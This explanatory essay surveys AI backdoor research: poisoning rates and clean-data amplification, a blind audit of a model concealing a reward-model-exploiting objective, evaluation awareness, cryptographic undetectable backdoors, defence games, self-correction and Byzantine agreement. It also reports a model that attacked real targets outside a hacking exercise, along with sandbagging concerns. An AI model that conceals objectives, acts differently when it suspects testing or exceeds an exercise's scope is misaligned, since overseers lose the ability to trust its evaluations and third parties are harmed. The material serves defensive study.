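An auditor who finds the trigger can demonstrate the violation, but guessing the trigger is rarely practical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that include combinations of ordinary terms, the name of a connected tool, text on a web page the model retrieves, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. The last two never appear when a tester sends single prompts to the model alone. A model that passes its tests in a chat window may therefore still break its contract once it has access to email and files.

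Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that change the model's outputs and internal patterns in ways typical of a trigger. It needs access to the model's internals but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

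Researchers had planted these backdoors too. If a disposition did not come from poisoned examples, the model has none to recite. The scanner also has little to find if the trigger is a judgement about the situation, such as whether anyone is watching, rather than a piece of text. A scan of the weights can also miss a backdoor that is stored elsewhere. Matsuoka describes how conditional instructions hidden in an agent's long-term memory, a plugin or a tool's description can make an unaltered model misbehave on a trigger. For some backdoors in the weights, there are proofs that no efficient test can find them.

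### Blind audits

In most detection studies, the researchers testing the method know what they are looking for. A blind audit removes that advantage. In one such audit in 2025, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

The organisers trained the main model to exploit quirks in reward models, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that objective. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong, because it had learned that reward models favour this. Three of the four teams identified the objective, with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed to identify it.

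Success depended on access, as it does for chips. The exercise was still easier than a real audit. The organisers had planted the objective, so the training data contained traces of it for the teams to find. The objective also influenced many ordinary answers, whereas a component that breaks its contract selectively may behave perfectly until a trigger occurs.

### How little poisoned data it takes

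Someone outside the company that trains a model could plant a backdoor in it by publishing poisoned text on the open web, where companies get training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Souly and colleagues (2025) found about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Doubling the training data therefore doesn't halve the risk from a given set of poisoned documents.

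Other stages of training can be more or less resistant to poisoning. Li and Fung report that when a developer fine-tunes a finished model on a small dataset, attacks can work with as few as 15 to 100 poisoned examples. But Clarke and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which an attacker who poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data could not create a backdoor that worked on all prompts.

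A backdoor planted in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, also has to survive the later stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this in models that turn English instructions into computer commands. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put models of three sizes through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor emerged once fine-tuning had taught the models the format of the task. Training on preferences left it essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes weakened it modestly. It was stronger in larger models, as in the 2024 experiment. The poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a developer who checked only performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

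### Clean data that strengthens a poisoned set

Companies can screen training data before using it by reading it, filtering it by content, or training a small model on a suspect batch to see what happens. This screening relies on the compositional argument that a dataset is harmless if each of its parts is harmless. Clarke and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, found a counterexample in November 2026.

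Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This gave 5,000 poisoned examples, none containing a German word. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody.

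Each part of this data looks harmless by itself, because a model trained on only the poisoned lists or only the clean lists behaves normally. The backdoor appears only when a model trains on both. Longer training doesn't explain it, because a model trained for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave no German answers.

The effect also occurred in settings with no teacher model and no hidden signal in the numbers:

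| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Trained on poisoned examples without the clean ones | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small image classifier mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The second experiment used bird names from an 1838 book. The poisoned examples were names that have gone out of use, and the clean ones were names people still use. The third experiment, which bears more directly on safety, used poisoned examples of an assistant gaming a task's criteria under an instruction to do so. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, so that a model will connect bad behaviour with being asked for it and behave well otherwise. Here the total number of examples was fixed, and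 the rate of misaligned answers peaked when only a fifth to a quarter of the examples were poisoned. Under a normal prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers no more often than an untrained model, which gave them 4.3% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links the German teacher trait to the number-list task instead of the name Michael. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so either could go with the trait, and training favours the task because learning that link takes a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary conversations contain no such lists, so the model shows no German there. The clean lists involve the same task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves only the name.

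They express this as a regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger. The share of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger is then

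L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With their illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Unrelated data has q = 0, so adding it doesn't change L. With only 100 poisoned lists, L could not exceed 1/16, or about 6%, regardless of the amount of clean data.

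The experiments broadly fit this pattern. German replies fell to zero when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names from all examples, in all nine settings they tried. However, the formula does not explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data.

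Researchers planted all of these backdoors deliberately, in small models and mostly by training only a few added weights. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining, but Clarke and colleagues describe how it could arise by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If the chemistry specialist, for example, had an unwanted trait, its outputs would act as the poison and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data, and chemistry would become the trigger. One remedy they propose is to remove the features that identify each source before mixing the data, but they have not tested it.

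### Models that suspect a test

The year 2024 is a crude clue that a model is in real use. Current models can draw on any detail in a prompt, such as an implausible company name or a convenient opportunity to misbehave, to recognise that someone is testing them. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

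This figure concerns only the model's awareness of being tested, which is half of what a selective violation needs. The other half is breaking its contract when it thinks nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's software recognised the test, but the harm came from the second set of engine settings. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same way everywhere keeps its contract. Because awareness figures alone can't show whether behaviour changes, an evaluator has to compare how often the model misbehaves when it takes a situation for a test with how often it does so when it takes the same situation for real. If both rates were 1%, the awareness would be harmless, while rates of 0% and 5% would be alarming.

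Passed tests are weaker evidence when the model shows signs of suspecting a test. Suppose a model shows no violations in 3,000 tests, which puts its failure rate under test conditions below about 0.1%. If it visibly considered the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 120 remain, and those support a bound of only 3/120, or 2.5%. Even that bound may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

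*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The choice could be as minor as remarking on the test or as serious as refraining from sabotage. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

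Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

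AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The stated belief in a simulation therefore does not seem to have caused the behaviour, which nobody had deliberately trained into the model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

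Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). To settle it, evaluators would need a scenario that the newer models don't recognize as a test. Such scenarios get harder to build as the models improve, and evaluators can't run the test on real targets instead.

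### An outside review of a real safety argument

Anthropic publishes reports that argue from this kind of evidence to a conclusion about catastrophic risk, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was about the tests of the model's dispositions. They had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, and evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, might have weakened them. METR would have been less confident if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such experience is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, but it gives little assurance about a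 trigger that hasn't occurred yet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers later models, among them Mythos 5. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, one step worse than the "very low" of the previous report. The argument consists of eight claims, and five of them carry most of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
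- The misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts may have escaped notice, but its expected harm is low.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.

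The fourth claim, which covers selective violation, is weaker than the third. In the third, Anthropic argues that pervasive misalignment is improbable, but in the fourth it argues only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is small. Part of the support for the third claim comes from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned. That evidence is open to the same doubt as the detectors above, because a planted disposition may be easier to notice than one that arises by itself.

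Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

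Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing resembles an interface-only contract, because it depends on what the model is unable to do. But new models tend to be more capable than old ones, whereas the tank's inlet pipe doesn't get wider. A limit on capability also has to be measured, and a model could deliberately do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. METR's agreement therefore covers the models in the report, and a more capable successor would need a new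 argument.

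## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would escape every test that runs in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using assumptions that cryptographers already rely on. Better detectors and audits may eventually find many other backdoors that current methods miss.

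In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications whose right answers it knows. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then charge applicants for making these changes.

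### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a classifier h. A dishonest procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ to which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts h̃]|

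is negligible. Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that the attacker can raise by using longer keys. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only submit inputs and observe outputs can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from the honestly trained model h. It is white-box undetectable if this also holds for tests that can read all the weights. h̃ must be about as accurate as h on ordinary inputs, since otherwise a test could distinguish them by measuring accuracy.

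### Triggers that work like signatures

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier whose inputs are long enough. It rests on digital signatures, which let people check who wrote a message. The signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with a public key. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

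The altered classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier, h. The two classifiers can therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester without the private key would have to forge a signature. Because the signature scheme is assumed to be secure, no efficient test has a realistic chance of doing so.

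This trigger is harder to find than the 64-bit code in the tank sensor. An engineer who read the sensor's software would find the code and could use it. The altered classifier contains only the public key, which can be used to recognise triggers but doesn't help anyone produce them. Even a tester with the complete program can't efficiently find an input on which h̃ differs from h. But the tester might notice that the program contains a signature check, so the theorem guarantees only black-box undetectability.

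Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones, so an investigator can't work out the next trigger from a log of past attacks. An investigator who has found the signature check can still use it to recognise triggers as they arrive. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, because an attacker can rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

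### What a certificate based on queries can support

Suppose a certifier uses efficient queries to decide whether a component meets its contract on every input. If h meets its contract, a useful certifier will almost always pass it. It must then pass h̃ almost as often, because otherwise its verdicts would efficiently distinguish the two. But h̃ breaks the contract on inputs that the key holder can produce at will. Under the signature assumption, a certificate based only on efficient queries therefore cannot support the claim that a component meets its contract on every input.

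This doesn't apply to components with few possible inputs. If a component keeps no memory, a tester can try all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit input. The statistical bound from clean tests is still as valid for h̃ as for h, because ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature.

Undetectable backdoors also undermine certificates of robustness. A bank might want assurance that no small change to an application can reverse the classifier's decision. If the classifier has an undetectable backdoor, nearly every application could have a slightly altered version that reverses the decision, and no efficient test could distinguish this classifier from a robust one.

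### When the weights reveal nothing

The white-box theorem gives the tester much more information but covers far fewer models. It concerns learning over random features, in which the first layer of a network has random weights that never change and training adjusts only the output layer. With random Fourier features, the classifier is

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

The vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random, and training sets the weights wᵢ. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of gᵢ and x.

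The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered vectors gᵢ have a hidden pattern, so adding the secret key to x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

Without the key, the altered vectors look like ordinary random ones. An efficient test that could distinguish the two would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. The guarantee holds even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one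 hidden layer, under a different assumption.

A proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor. The customer must also supply the random numbers or verify how the company generated them. This defence is workable if the company provides only computing power, but much harder to apply if the customer also relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

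This backdoor has two weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. First, the same key works for every input, so an investigator who obtains one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original. Second, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. The network was already that easy to fool, so the key gives its holder no real advantage.

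Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The payload is a near-collision. The trainer can add a secret vector z to any input x and get almost the same output, even though the two inputs are far apart. Without z, no efficient algorithm can find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. A system that recognises people by comparing such outputs could mistake one person for another.

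Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the altered network from an honest one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), or 1% if the first layer compresses its input by a factor of 10,000. Such a tester could find near-collisions by exhaustive search, but honest networks of this kind contain them too, so finding one doesn't prove tampering.

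*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. However, its proof compares the altered model with a clean model with added random noise, not with the unmodified model.

### What the theorems leave open for language models

These results all concern a trainer who builds the backdoor deliberately. They don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, or that white-box inspection fails for every kind of model. Each white-box proof depends on the trainer hiding the key in a particular source of randomness.

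*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives the closest result for language models.

This work proves that a trainer can plant backdoors that are white-box undetectable and whose triggers outsiders can't reproduce from examples. But the proof applies only if honest training also ends with an obfuscation step, which rewrites the model so that no efficient test can distinguish it from another rewritten model with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical, and a customer could refuse an obfuscated model.

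*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows a related result for filters that screen a language model's prompts or responses from outside the model. Under cryptographic assumptions, some prompt-filtering tasks and some response-filtering tasks are impossible for any efficient filter. A safety argument that treats the model as a black box and relies only on the filter therefore has a gap similar to that of a certificate based on queries.

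Defenders fare better when the attacker can only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on m labelled examples installs the rule, a defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as reliably as the attacker's. Because this training is itself a way to learn the rule, efficient training can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

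Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The defender's examples must include labelled triggers, which an auditor may not have before the first incident. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret, tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights. A dishonest trainer can do all three, so the theorem offers little protection against one.

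### A game between attacker and defender

The theorems from 2022 concern a tester who must judge a model without knowing which input to examine. A monitor in service has an easier task, because it sees each input as it arrives and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

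1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from F that gives a different answer from f at x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and must say which.

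The defender can read the whole function. The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Θ means "up to a constant factor". The number d is the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible pattern of answers. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

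The defender wins by predicting what the original function would have answered. The defender uses the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, a sample small enough that it probably contains no altered input. If one input in a million is altered, a sample of 200,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. The defender uses the sample to predict the answer for the input in question, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

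This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, if one-way functions and the kind of obfuscation described above exist. In their proof, the attacker obfuscates both functions so that the defender can't efficiently tell whether the answer at x* has changed.

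Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, it reaches depth 31 or more with probability less than one in two million. Christiano and colleagues' defence rejects inputs that go too deep.

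To see why this catches the trigger, suppose that x* reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the altered one. Every input that matches x* on the bits examined along both paths ends at the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs, which make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁶¹, then a + b must be at least 61. Because x* was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree, a is almost certainly 30 or less. Then b is at least 31, and the defender rejects x*. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

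Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly because a backdoor resembles deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cautions that the results are informative only to the extent that the analogy holds. The situations in which a deceptive model misbehaves result from its design and training, not from a random draw. A defence that relies on learning is also doubtful if learning produced the disposition to deceive. For that reason, Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model computes its answer, as the depth check does. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. A real developer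 also has the training data and history, which the defender in the game lacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes make any backdoor in a suspect component harmless without finding out whether it has one. The 2022 paper includes one such method, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the component's answers. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes.

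Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a different approach that builds on program self-correction, a technique from the 1980s. The simplest case is a component f that should compute a linear function L, where inputs and outputs are whole numbers modulo N. Linearity means that L(x + r) = L(x) + L(r). To find L(x), the user draws r uniformly at random and computes

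f(x + r) − f(r).

If both answers are correct, the result is L(x + r) − L(r) = L(x).

For example, let f compute 7x modulo 101, with a backdoor that makes it return 0 for x = 40 instead of the correct 78. With r = 25, the user asks for f(65), which is 51, and f(25), which is 74. The difference is −23, which equals 78 modulo 101, so the user gets the correct answer without sending 40 to the component. The method fails only if r is 0 or 40, because one of the two queries is then 40.

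In general, suppose that f is wrong on a share δ of all inputs. Since r is uniformly random, so is x + r, whatever x is. Each query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability δ, and the probability that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2δ. This bound holds for every x, including the trigger. If δ is below 1/4, the user can repeat the calculation k times with fresh values of r and take the majority answer, which is wrong with probability at most

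exp(−2k(1/2 − 2δ)²).

Self-correction turns a guarantee about most inputs into one about every input. If f passes 3,000 tests on uniformly random inputs, its error rate δ is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One calculation is then wrong with probability at most 0.2%, and the majority answer of five calculations is wrong less than once in ten million. The scrambling circuits in chips also rely on randomised queries.

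The argument requires f to be a fixed function, because a component with a clock could pass all the tests and then answer every query wrongly after a set date. The correct answers must also have the necessary structure, and the user must know what it is. But the method doesn't depend on how the component works inside, so it can defeat even a backdoor that nobody could detect.

Subtracting random queries doesn't carry over directly to inputs that are lists of n real numbers from a bounded region, because a shifted input may fall outside the region or in a part of it where the attacker has concentrated the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a straight line with x, each uniformly distributed over the region on its own. They extend the line through the component's two answers to estimate the answer at x, then repeat this and take the median of the estimates. The number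 of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But small errors in the component's ordinary answers can grow by a factor proportional to n.

They prove similar results for two other classes:

| The right answers are close to | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| a linear function of n real numbers | extend a line through two random points | errors grow by a factor of order n |
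| a polynomial of degree d | fit a curve through d + 1 random points on a line | errors grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ |
| a "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits | find the important patterns with queries, then measure their weights with trusted examples | the component must be very accurate to begin with |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parity patterns in which none of the nonzero weights is very small. Each parity pattern records whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are Fourier-heavy. The method produces a complete new model and determines its weights from the trusted examples, not the suspect component.

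All three methods assume that ordinary inputs are uniformly distributed. The attacker may choose which input to attack but doesn't control the correct answers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker instead chooses the original function, and the trigger is random.

No such method works for every function. If the right answers have no structure, correct answers at other inputs provide no information about the answer at x. Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the suspect component is then essentially no better than collecting fresh labelled examples and building a new model. Nobody knows how to describe the desired behaviour of a language model as a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a short sum of parities, so none of these guarantees currently applies to it. A user who can't rely on such structure needs another safeguard, such as a proof attached to each output.

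## Agreement among computers when some of them lie

Self-correction sends several queries to one suspect component. Engineers can instead design the system to send the same query to several components and tolerate a few that lie. But a lying component can send different answers to different parts of the system. If a sensor reports to one controller that the tank is nearly full and to another that it is half empty, the two controllers work against each other even though each acts correctly on its own reading.

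Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that it takes 3f + 1 computers for the honest ones to agree when f are faulty, so tolerating one faulty computer takes four in total. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, engineers had generally assumed until then that three were enough.

### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story. Generals camped around an enemy city communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who may then exchange messages. An algorithm solves the problem if it meets two conditions whatever the traitors do:

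- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In a computer system, the commander is the unit that supplies an input, the lieutenants are the processors that use it, and a traitor is a component with a Byzantine fault. If every member has a value to share, each takes a turn as commander.

The solutions assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when an expected message is missing. The network is therefore a trusted part of the system. Detecting a missing message also requires a deadline and clocks that roughly agree.

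### Why three computers cannot tolerate one liar

With a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can create three situations that the loyal generals cannot tell apart:

| Traitor | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 reports to Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 1 reports to Lieutenant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "retreat" | "attack" |
| Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | "retreat" | "attack" |
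| Commander | attack | retreat | "retreat" | "attack" |

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered an attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. If Lieutenant 1 is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered a retreat, so Lieutenant 2 must retreat.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. These are the same messages he received when Lieutenant 2 was lying, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 receives the same messages as when Lieutenant 1 was lying, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have obeyed different orders, which breaks the first condition.

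Pease and colleagues prove that three computers cannot reach agreement when one of them lies, even with endless rounds of messages, because the liar can keep inventing matching messages. A larger group doesn't help unless a larger share of it is honest. If some algorithm let six computers tolerate two liars, three computers could run it by each simulating two of the six. One liar among the three would control only two of the six, so the three could reach agreement despite the liar, which the proof rules out.

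The same limit applies when the generals need to agree only approximately. Lamport and colleagues show that if three generals could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes, they could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", which would solve the original problem.

### Four computers, round by round

Suppose a system has a tank sensor and three controllers, and at most one of the four lies. In the first round, the sensor sends its reading to each controller. In the second, each controller tells the other two what it received. Every controller then has three numbers and uses the median.

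Suppose that the sensor is honest and reads 91, but Controller 3 lies:

- In round 1, all three controllers receive 91.
- In round 2, Controller 3 claims to Controller 1 that it received 50, and to Controller 2 that it received 20.
- Controller 1 has 91, 91 and 50, Controller 2 has 91, 91 and 20, and both use 91.

Suppose instead that the sensor lies:

- In round 1, it sends 91 to Controller 1, 50 to Controller 2 and 70 to Controller 3.
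- In round 2, all three controllers pass on what they received, because the only liar is the sensor.
- Every controller has 91, 50 and 70, and all three use 70.

If the true level was 91, the controllers have agreed on a false reading and will leave the inlet open. The algorithm guarantees only that they act on the same number. The system needs more sensors to guarantee that the number is right.

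Suppose four controllers each have their own sensor and share its reading by this algorithm. All honest controllers then have the same list of four readings, at least three of which are within 2 of the true level. The second-highest reading is also within 2, because a single false value can't push it outside the range of the honest ones. If the valve shuts whenever at least two controllers request it, one dishonest controller can't hold it open or shut it on its own. The original proof that the level stays below 95 then works again, even if one controller or its sensor has a hidden trigger, but it now assumes that the valve counts requests correctly.

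Tolerating more liars takes more rounds and many more messages. The 1982 algorithm needs f + 1 rounds to tolerate f liars, and no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer. With four members and one liar, the last round takes 3 × 2 = 6 messages. With ten members and three liars, it takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024.

### Quorums

Many later protocols collect votes instead. A member commits to a value once it has seen votes for it from a quorum, a group of some fixed size q. If there are n members and up to f of them lie, q has to meet two requirements:

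- The liars may stay silent, so the honest members must be able to form a quorum alone: q ≤ n − f.
- Two quorums must never support different values. Any two groups of q members share at least 2q − n members, and if that number is at least f + 1, one of the shared members is honest. An honest member votes for only one value, so the quorums must support the same one.

Setting q to its largest permitted value, n − f, turns the second requirement into 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 members, a quorum has 2f + 1 members and any two quorums share at least f + 1. For example, if three of ten members are liars, a quorum has seven members and any two quorums share at least four.

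### What signatures and trusted voters change

The three-general proof depends on a lieutenant being able to misreport an order. If the commander signs every order and nobody can forge the signature, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 can't produce a signed "retreat" that a loyal commander never sent. A traitorous commander can still sign "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. But the lieutenants exchange the signed orders, so both have the same two and apply the same rule for choosing between them, such as "retreat if in doubt". They also know the commander is the traitor, since nobody else could have signed both.

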